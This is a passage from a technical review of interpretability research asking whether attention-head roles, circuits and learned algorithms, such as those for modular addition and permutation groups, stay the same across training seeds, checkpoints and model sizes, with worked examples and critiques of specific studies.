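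Sinks don't seem to explain the dip. Ran-Milo and colleagues left out the first three layers and the last one because earlier work had found weaker sinks there. If the retrained models resemble GPT-2 in this respect, sinks would raise scores more in the middle layers than in the outer ones.

The stability paper's own data raise a more serious doubt. The paper also compares different heads within the same layer of the same model. Heads in early and late layers closely resemble each other, while those in middle layers are the most distinct, so this curve has much the same shape as the stability curve. A head in layer 1 may score close to 1.0 because almost any head in layer 1 would match it. As an invented example, if different heads had a typical cosine of 0.95 within layer 1 and 0.30 within layer 5, the stability scores of 1.0 and 0.70 would exceed what an arbitrary head would get by 0.05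 and 0.40. Seeds would then reproduce more of what distinguishes individual heads in layer 5, the "unstable" layer. The true within-layer values might still leave the dip in place. The published curves would allow a rough version of this correction. Until someone makes it, the dip shows that middle-layer patterns are harder to match, but not that the heads' roles are less reproducible.

### Weight decay

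The most practical finding concerns the optimizer. Half of the configurations used Adam, a standard optimizer, and the other half used AdamW, which adds weight decay: at every step it also shrinks each weight slightly towards zero. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the update is

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,u,$$

where $u$ is Adam's usual step. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and, for most models, $\eta$ to 0.0001, which shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000 per step.

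AdamW clearly raised head stability in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks, but only slightly in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, hardly changed, so models that predict text equally well could still differ in how stable their heads are across seeds. In the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models, the optimizer settings differed only in weight decay, which is therefore the likely cause. The GPT-2 small runs are a weaker test because the AdamW version also had twice the learning rate.

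The researchers tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position, and its query weights help determine how much more attention it gives one position than another. The correlation between query weight size and layer stability was negative in nearly every configuration, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 among the 8-layer models. In the 2-layer models it was always exactly 1 or −1 because there were only two data points.

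Weight decay might make seeds converge on the same roles, or it might just make attention less sharp. Suppose two heads each attend more to a different one of two tokens, with a logit difference of 1. Their attention weights are (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), with a cosine of 0.65. If larger query weights triple the logit difference, the attention weights become (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), and the cosine falls to 0.10, although each head still attends more to the same token as before. Weight decay can therefore raise the similarity score by keeping query weights small, without making the roles agree any better. The researchers confirmed that AdamW keeps the heads' outputs smaller, which fits both explanations. Measuring how sharp the attention was in each set of models would help to tell them apart.

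### Are the unstable heads the important ones?

Auditors could ignore the heads that vary between seeds if those heads had little effect on the model's performance. To check, the researchers set the output of each head in the anchor model to zero and measured how much perplexity rose. They then correlated this rise with the head's stability, separately for each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, but tended to become more negative in later layers. A negative correlation means that removing a less stable head tends to raise perplexity more.

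The conclusion of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* suggests that the components most critical for performance may be the hardest to replicate. The data don't support a claim this strong. Each correlation is based on the 8, 12 or 16 heads of one layer in one model, and with eight heads it would have to exceed roughly 0.71 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. The paper's plain-language summary limits the claim to "some deeper layers". Still, the data show no sign that unstable heads are generally unimportant, so an auditor has no good reason to leave them out.

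### Fifty training runs for studying seeds

Scoring every head reveals little about any particular role. The alternative is to define a role in advance and look for it in each seed, which requires many training runs with saved checkpoints. Most of this work uses *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a public set of runs that extends the Pythia models. It adds nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the five original models, this makes 50 runs, each with 154 checkpoints from the untrained network to step 143,000.

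The seed in these runs sets both the starting weights and how documents are shuffled and packed into training batches. Studies that use these runs therefore can't separate the effects of the two.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs in several ways, but did not compare individual heads. They trained probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations) for seven tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and named entities. The probes' accuracy followed similar paths in all seeds, with most of the improvement between steps 1,000 and 10,000. They concluded that token representations remain similar across seeds, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the same information becomes readable at about the same time. They compared probe directions directly only between successive checkpoints of the same run, where the angles were around 20° late in training.

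They also summarized the weights of each checkpoint by statistics such as their norm and variance, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. All but two of the 50 runs passed through the states in order. The exceptions, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, returned to earlier states, had sudden jumps in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. A new seed can occasionally produce an abnormal model, so it makes sense to check for this before comparing heads across seeds.

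Even the normal runs differ in behaviour, although their overall accuracy is nearly the same. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the seeds' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four options, two seeds with this kappa would give the same answer 62.5% of the time if they chose each option equally often. Some differences between their heads are therefore to be expected.

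### Previous-token heads: regular timing, variable place

Trott studied previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with information about the preceding token, in models trained from nine seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M). He gave each model ten English stories and calculated, for each head, the average share of a token's attention that went to the token just before it, excluding the first token of each sentence because it has no predecessor. He then tracked the highest average in each model over 16 checkpoints.

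In every seed, this maximum began to rise at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all sizes and seeds. The larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher values. For models of the same size trained from different seeds, the curves had an average correlation of 0.99.

These figures make the timing look more exact than it is. Curves that all stay flat, rise once and level off will correlate highly even if they rise at somewhat different times. The checkpoints before step 1,000 are also spaced by doubling, with none between 512 and 1,000, so the start of the rise is known only to within about a factor of two. The regularity is convincing within that margin, and it held for each of the ten stories separately in the smallest model.

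The head's location was less regular. In the six-layer 14M model, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, previous-token attention tended somewhat to peak in the middle layers. When Trott divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, the results on location changed but those on timing did not. An auditor who looked for the head only in the layer where it appeared in another seed would miss it in many seeds, but should find it by searching all layers with the same score.

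Trott showed that the attention pattern recurs but, as he notes, didn't test what the heads contribute to the output. A head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its contribution. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 12% of heads are inactive on average, meaning that ablating them in specific contexts changes accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by less than one percentage point. The measures that worked best for finding such heads used the size of a head's output, which its attention pattern doesn't reveal.

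### From attention to effect

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a related role. They looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the original 14M model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. To test the heads' effect, they zeroed the weights that determine where these heads attend, and did the same to two other heads in the layer for comparison. They then measured how well the distances between the model's representations of a word in different sentences predicted human ratings of how related the meanings were. In the intact model, these distances explained only 15% of the variance in the ratings. Ablating the two heads lowered this figure by about 3 percentage points more than ablating the other two did, a difference equal to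 about a fifth of the intact model's score.

Rivière and Trott repeated the attention part of their analysis on nine other seeds and got the same result as for previous-token heads. Attention to the disambiguating word rose between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed, and the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest. Rivière and Trott take this as a sign that different mechanisms may support the same ability. A simpler possibility is that these are mostly the previous-token heads that Trott had found, because the disambiguating word always came directly before the noun and any previous-token head would attend to it. In the original model, Rivière and Trott found heads that favoured the disambiguating word over other preceding tokens, but the preference did not hold when they inserted "kind of" before the noun or used verbs. They also didn't repeat the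 ablations in the other seeds, so we don't know whether the heads there have the same effect.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took ten seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes and found the first checkpoint at which each model answered a single prompt correctly. One such prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. All ten seeds of the 160M and 410M models learned to do this, but at widely varying points in training, and some seeds of the smaller models never did.

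Baherwani and colleagues then patched the attention patterns of the first successful checkpoint, one head at a time, into the checkpoint before it. They discarded heads that were turning into attention sinks, many of which ranked among the most effective, because they wanted heads with interpretable patterns. Patching the 16 most effective remaining heads together recovered most of the improvement. These 16 included a previous-token head and a head that attends to the token to be copied. This is causal evidence that the attention patterns matter, but it is limited because they excluded the attention sinks and chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt that they used for the test.

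The variable timing is compatible with Trott's result. Previous-token attention is a simple pattern that helps with almost any text, while copying a whole string also requires other heads. A role can therefore appear in every seed long before some of the models acquire an ability that depends on it.

Some abilities are missing in many seeds. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with John giving something to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers traced this ability in GPT-2 small to a circuit that includes name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. Baherwani and colleagues found that most Pythia seeds of about that size often failed on their example of this task. A name-mover head found in one model may therefore have no counterpart in a model trained from another seed, because that model can't do the task.

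A head's importance can also vary between prompts within the same model. Baherwani and colleagues compared the 16 most effective heads for different copying prompts in the seven 410M runs that solved all the prompts (including seed 4, an outlier in PolyPythias). In the original run, two of the prompts shared 10 of their 16 heads, but in seed 9 they shared only 2, barely more than the one or two expected by chance. In a model like seed 9, a list of "copying heads" from one prompt hardly applies to another prompt, let alone to a retrained model. It would make sense to test a head on several prompts in its own model before looking for its counterpart in another.

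## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm, and can analysis tell?

Networks trained on the same task often share a general method but differ in how they carry it out. The clearest evidence comes from networks that do modular addition or compose permutations and are small enough to analyze completely. Even for these, researchers have disagreed about what the networks compute, and have more than once redescribed two supposedly different algorithms as versions of one. Language models are even harder to analyze, because repeated analysis of a single unchanged model can produce quite different circuits.

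### One method for combining permutations

A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into a third and each one has an inverse. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group called $S_5$, since one reordering followed by another is also one of the 120. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to take two elements $a$ and $b$ of a group and output their product $ab$.

They explained the networks with representations in the mathematical sense of the word. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every group element in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, so $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The algorithm has three steps:

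1. Convert $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$ and use it as the logit of $c$.

The trace is largest for the identity, the operation that changes nothing, and $abc^{-1}$ is the identity exactly when $c = ab$. For example, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$, which is largest at $\theta = 0$.

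A group has several basic representations, and a network can use any subset of them and add up the resulting logits. Chughtai and colleagues looked most closely at an $S_5$ network that used two: the "sign" representation, which records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" representation, which uses 4×4 matrices. Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the 120 logits, and deleting the remainder did not change the loss. Deleting the standard representation's product from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for uniform guessing among the 120 answers.

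Chughtai and colleagues then trained this network from 50 seeds. It most often learned the sign and standard representations, but with some seeds it learned others, and the number of representations varied. They also trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the same general algorithm every time. This is good evidence for weak universality and against the strong form. Someone who knows the algorithm can list the representations a new $S_5$ network might use, but has to inspect the network to find out which ones it uses.

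*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) soon offered a rival account of the same kind of network. A smaller group within a larger one divides it into equal-sized blocks called cosets. In $S_5$, for instance, the 24 permutations that send object 2 to place 4 form one such block. In this account, each neuron has its own block and receives an input near zero when the product lies in it. When the neuron fires, it favours the permutations outside the block. The network thus finds the product by elimination, without explicitly multiplying matrices.

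In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that connects the representation account and the coset account. The matrices of a representation reorder a small set of vectors. For the standard representation of $S_5$, there are five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the matrices reorder them just as the permutations reorder five objects. Each neuron corresponds to one ordered pair of vectors, and its weights fit both accounts.

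This also makes the choice of representations look less arbitrary. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs a set of five vectors and therefore at least $5^2 = 25$ neurons. A related representation, also with 4×4 matrices, needs ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons, and Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned it less often. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest vector set gives the correct order of how often they are learned, while ranking them by matrix size does not. Neither ranking predicts which representations a single seed will learn.

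Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy without running the network on every input. If the explanation describes a network well, the proof should be short and the bound high. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. For about half they could guarantee nothing, and inspection showed that many of these departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs. Yet all 100 had the neuron-level properties that the two earlier accounts describe, so a researcher who checked only those properties would have concluded that the networks all worked the same way.

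Causal tests did not settle the question either. Wu and colleagues took a network for which the coset account could not be right and repeated the interventions that had seemed to support that account. The results again seemed to support it.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that the networks learned at least two different algorithms. Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number $t$ sits at $30t$ degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

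The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the angle for the number 2. A network can't add angles directly, but it can multiply the coordinates of the two points and combine the products, using the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. The attention mechanism can perform the multiplication.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

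1. The point for 8 is $(-0.5, -0.866)$ and the point for 6 is $(-1, 0)$. Their midpoint is $(-0.75, -0.433)$, which lies inside the circle in the direction 210°.
2. Doubling this angle gives 420°, or 60°, and so the answer 2. Doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The midpoint of 11 and 3 lies at 30°, for example, and doubling gives 60° again.
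3. To double the angle without multiplying, the network can use absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. For the midpoint $(x, y)$ it computes $|x| - |y| = 0.317$ and $(|x+y| - |x-y|)/\sqrt{2} = 0.612$. The point $(0.317, 0.612)$ lies at about 63°, and the nearest number is 2.

This is the simplest version, and the trained networks used a more elaborate one. The logits for a candidate answer $c$, with $w$ as the angle between neighbouring numbers, are

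$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} \approx \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but zero for opposite numbers such as 8 and 2, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish the sums of opposite pairs. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

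To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with constant attention, which always weights both inputs equally. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, and those with mostly constant attention the pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues explain this by proposing that attention supplies the multiplication the clock needs, while width strengthens the layers that can compute the absolute values the pizza needs. Some networks near the boundary seemed to mix the two algorithms.

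Many networks learned neither the clock nor the pizza. Of the transformers that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The clock and the pizza are well understood, but they don't cover everything that such networks learn, and Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions largely unanalyzed.

### Are they one algorithm after all?

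*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all use the same strategy. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

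A circle that places the numbers in a different order can give a similar clue. If each step on the 12-hour clock moved the hand by 120° instead of 30°, then 1, 4, 7 and 10 would share one position, and a neuron tuned to that position would detect a remainder of 1 on division by 3. These four numbers form a coset. With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers share a position, but a neuron can still respond to a group of numbers that are close together on the circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each circle narrows down the possible answers, and the correct one is the number that fits all the circles.

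The number of circles this strategy needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this growth in clocks, pizzas and MLPs. They also replaced first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves, one for each input, and the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. Later layers of the transformers needed additional terms that depend on $a + b$.

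McCracken and colleagues still treated the clock and the pizza as different implementations of the shared strategy. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, challenged this distinction. If a network used the clock algorithm, the inputs to its MLP neurons should trace a circle, whereas the midpoints of the pizza algorithm fill a disc. The team found the same disc in one clock and one pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance. Comparisons over hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result. Only MLPs that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a different shape, a torus. The disc is a projection of this torus.

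Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Their theorem alone can't establish this, because it assumes first-layer neurons of a form that already excludes the clock. The conclusion therefore depends on how well real neurons fit that form. The shared disc also doesn't explain why Zhong and colleagues found that the two inputs' effects on the logits were 99% similar in their main pizza network but 33% similar in their main clock network. Two networks can have the same geometry in one layer and still process it differently afterwards.

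Whether two networks "learned the same algorithm" therefore depends on how closely one describes them.

| Level of description | Do separately trained networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, once they have solved the task |
| General method | Yes for most published cases, as representations or approximate cosets |
| Geometry of the first hidden layer | Same disc in clock and pizza networks, torus in some MLPs |
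| Effect of each input on the logits | Differs between clock and pizza networks |
| Choice of circles or representations | Varies with the seed |

Networks agree at the more abstract levels, partly by definition, since an abstract description rules out less. They don't agree on which circles they use, so an auditor couldn't rely on deleting one particular circle to disable a behaviour across networks.

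### How many explanations fit one network?

Even a single network may have several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. With the same weights, the neuron computes OR if activations of 1 and above count as "true", and AND if only 2 does.

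The ambiguity remained when Méloux and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, including under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one. The study also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

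These counts overstate how different the explanations are, because two circuits that differ by one connection count as two. The networks are also tiny, and most of them learned a single logic gate, so the counts are weak evidence about language models. But the ambiguity doesn't come from noise or scarce data. Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit and still could not single one out, even by preferring the simplest, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. They suggest either requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out, or accepting several explanations as long as each predicts the effects of interventions. Accepting several may be enough for an auditor who looks at one model, but not for a researcher comparing two, who might find one valid circuit in the first, another in the second, and mistake the difference for a change of mechanism.

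### How much does a circuit change when researchers repeat the analysis?

Nobody can test every circuit in a language model, so automated methods score each connection by its effect on the output, average the scores over many prompts, and keep the highest-scoring connections. Exact scores require a separate patching run for every connection, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how far the resulting circuits depend on the prompts and settings. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the latter's instruction-tuned version on three standard tasks, and compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

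$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 of them have a Jaccard index of $72/128 \approx 0.56$. Méloux and colleagues found the same average index when they resampled the same prompts 100 times, with replacement, and reran the analysis on each sample without changing the model. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference to how much they varied.

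Changing the method's settings could alter the circuit even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant of the method found a circuit of 10 connections for a task about comparing years, and another found 28. The two circuits shared only three connections, giving an index of 0.086. They matched the model's answers about equally well, so accuracy could not be used to choose between them. Some of the low overlap comes from the difference in size, since the index would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all 10 connections of the smaller one.

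Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling exceeds 0.8. This standard is harsh for small circuits, because two circuits of six connections that share five have an index of only 0.71. The circuits in the study also often reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, disagreeing with the full model on 44% of inputs on average under resampling. Circuits that reproduce it well might be more stable. As Méloux and colleagues point out, instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because some of the variation may come from small samples and rough estimates.

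Better estimates do help. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improved EAP-IG, a common method that changes the input gradually from an altered prompt to the original one. At each of $K$ steps it records the gradient $g_k$ of the output with respect to a connection's activation $a$. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, while the new method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in its own step:

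$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

If the activation rises by 0.9 in a first step, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in a second, where the gradient is 5, the output rises by about $0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$. CEAP gives this score, while EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average gradient and gives $1 \times 3 = 3$. Across four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, CEAP's circuits overlapped under resampling at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

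Even with more precise scores, the circuit found depends on the prompt's wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher identified a circuit separately for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different templates, so a single circuit for the whole task may not exist. An auditor who tested the old version of a model with one template and the new version with another could find two almost disjoint circuits even if the two versions were identical.

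Méloux and colleagues had found a much higher overlap, about 0.80, when they paraphrased prompts. The two results are compatible because Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before extracting a circuit and did not paraphrase the agreement task.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, in the hope that these would reuse one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. Shared connections are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless the overlap is greater than between unrelated tasks.

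Faithfulness scores divide the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so they become extreme when the full model's effect is small. If an altered prompt shifts the full model's output measure by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21 instead of the ideal 1, although the gap is only 0.2. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that this explains most of the very bad scores on individual prompts. A circuit might therefore look less faithful in a new version of a model only because altering the prompt changes the new version's output less.

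### Circuits with guarantees

Two methods from 2026 try to build stability into the search for circuits. *Certified Circuits* runs any existing discovery method many times, randomly deleting some of the examples before each run. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the method almost always selects it, certifies it as outside the circuit if the method almost never does, and otherwise gives no verdict. The certified decisions provably stay the same under any change to the dataset up to a fixed number of edits. An auditor comparing versions can set aside the components with no verdict, which might otherwise seem to be in the circuit in some versions and not others.

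*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software that mathematically verifies neural networks. The software can guarantee that a circuit keeps working over a continuous range of inputs, and over a range of values for the components outside it, while ordinary tests check only a sample of these inputs and values. It can also guarantee several forms of minimality, meaning roughly that the circuit contains nothing superfluous.

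Neither kind of guarantee means that a circuit is unique. A discovery method that always picked the same one of the 85 XOR circuits would be certified as perfectly stable, and a network can contain several circuits from which nothing can be removed. The guarantees also apply to only one model at a time.

### When do two circuits show two mechanisms?

Finding different circuits in two models is evidence of different mechanisms only if the circuits differ more than those from repeated analyses of one model. To check this, a researcher can resample the prompts, extract many circuits from each model with the same settings and templates, and compare the overlap within each model to the overlap between them. If the average overlap index is 0.56 within each model and 0.52 between them, resampling explains nearly all of the difference between the circuits. If it is 0.85 within each model and 0.40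 between them, resampling isn't enough to explain the difference, and a change in the model becomes a serious possibility. Comparisons of sparse autoencoder features need the same kind of baseline, because the features depend on the autoencoder's own seed.

This comparison works directly for a later checkpoint or a fine-tuned model, because the components keep their labels. For a model trained from a new seed, researchers first have to match its components to the original's, which adds errors. They can estimate these errors by hiding the labels on two circuits from the same model and checking how well the matching procedure recovers them.

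Even a large and repeatable difference between the circuits found in two models might only mean that the method found a different valid circuit in each. When the components keep their labels from one model to the other, researchers can test this by running the old circuit in the new model. If it reproduces the behaviour there as well as the new circuit does, the old mechanism may still be in place, and the difference between the circuits doesn't show that the mechanism has changed.

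## Do roles hold as training continues, as models grow and between model families?

Types of attention head are more stable than the roles of individual heads. Induction heads, for example, form early in training and appear in both small and large models. But the head that has a given role can change even within one training run, and different model families may solve the same task differently.

### When induction heads form

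Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each one benefited from context, using the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap in models with more than one layer rose from below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4, where it stayed. Induction heads formed during the same period. Model size made little difference to either result, although the timing is less certain for large models, for which the researchers had only about 15 time points.

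They also changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current token's key, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. This suggests that when models learn to use context depends partly on how hard the induction circuit is to learn.

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens doesn't carry over to models trained with other settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$ (the number of texts per weight update) and the context size $C$ (the length of each text in tokens). They found that induction heads begin to form after about

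$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. With a context of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 texts and about 407 million for a batch of 512. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no significant effect. Six of the settings gave similar results in three seeds each.

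All the Pythia models used batches of about 2 million tokens, so their agreement on timing is partly due to their shared settings. Trott found a small exception to this agreement: previous-token heads form slightly earlier in larger Pythia models. An auditor whose new model used a different batch size should expect the same heads to form at a different token count.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

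The best-known circuit in a language model chooses between two names. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit has 26 attention heads, and its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Induction heads provide the same information by another route. A previous-token head has already marked "went" as following "John", and the induction heads attend there.
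2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John". They pass on which name is repeated and, more importantly, where it first occurred.
3. Name-mover heads, also at the final "to", copy whichever name they attend to. The S-inhibition heads' output turns their attention away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The induction heads in this circuit indicate a position instead of copying the token they attend to. A head that meets the usual definition on random text can therefore play a different role in a particular task.

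GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of the prompts, by 3.56 logits on average. The circuit alone recovered 87% of this margin. The circuit looks for repeated names, so the model should struggle when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time. When they repeated "John" instead, it made this mistake 0.4% of the time. An auditor could repeat the test on a later version of the model without examining its internals, although another mechanism might produce the same mistake.

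### Different heads, same steps

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the Pythia models on four tasks over 300 billion training tokens to find out whether such a circuit survives further training.

| Task | Example | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The sentence about Mary and John | "Mary", not "John" |
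| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | A number above 32 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" |

They measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters and extracted circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint they scored the connections with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described above, and looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

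All but the smallest model ended with about the same performance on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster, and on the indirect-object task the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same pace as the 160M model. The relevant heads appeared at similar times in most models. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, as did successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Performance improved as these heads emerged or shortly afterwards.

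The heads in these roles then changed. In Pythia-160M, head (4,6), meaning head 6 in layer 4, began to act as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, with 90% of training still to come. The main successor head, (5,9), lost its role near the end of training, just as (11,0) became a stronger successor head. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level despite these changes. By contrast, more than 80% of the universal neurons in GPT-2 small still had counterparts at later checkpoints, though those neurons' roles may have changed.

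To test whether the steps of the indirect-object circuit had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching. This method replaces one head's output only along the route to a chosen set of later components, so it can isolate, say, what the S-inhibition heads contribute to the name movers. For each step they calculated the share of the total effect that came from heads of the expected types:

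$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{expected types}} |e_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_h|},$$

where $e_h$ is the effect of patching head $h$ along that route. Suppose that heads of the expected types have effects of 1.5 and 0.6, and the effects of all other heads add up to 0.7. The share is then $2.1/2.8 = 75\%$. Tigges and colleagues identified the heads afresh at each checkpoint, so the share could stay the same while one head replaced another.

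In the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. This is good evidence that the same types of head continued to do most of the computation, but weaker evidence that the algorithm stayed the same in detail. A head needed a copying score of only 10% to count as a name mover, while the name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%. The measure for the first step combined induction and duplicate-token heads, so it would not have fallen if a model had switched from one to the other.

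Tigges and colleagues made this check for only one of the four tasks and used one training run per size. Other seeds matter here because Baherwani and colleagues found that many Pythia models of about this size do poorly on the indirect-object task.

### How later components compensate for a lost head

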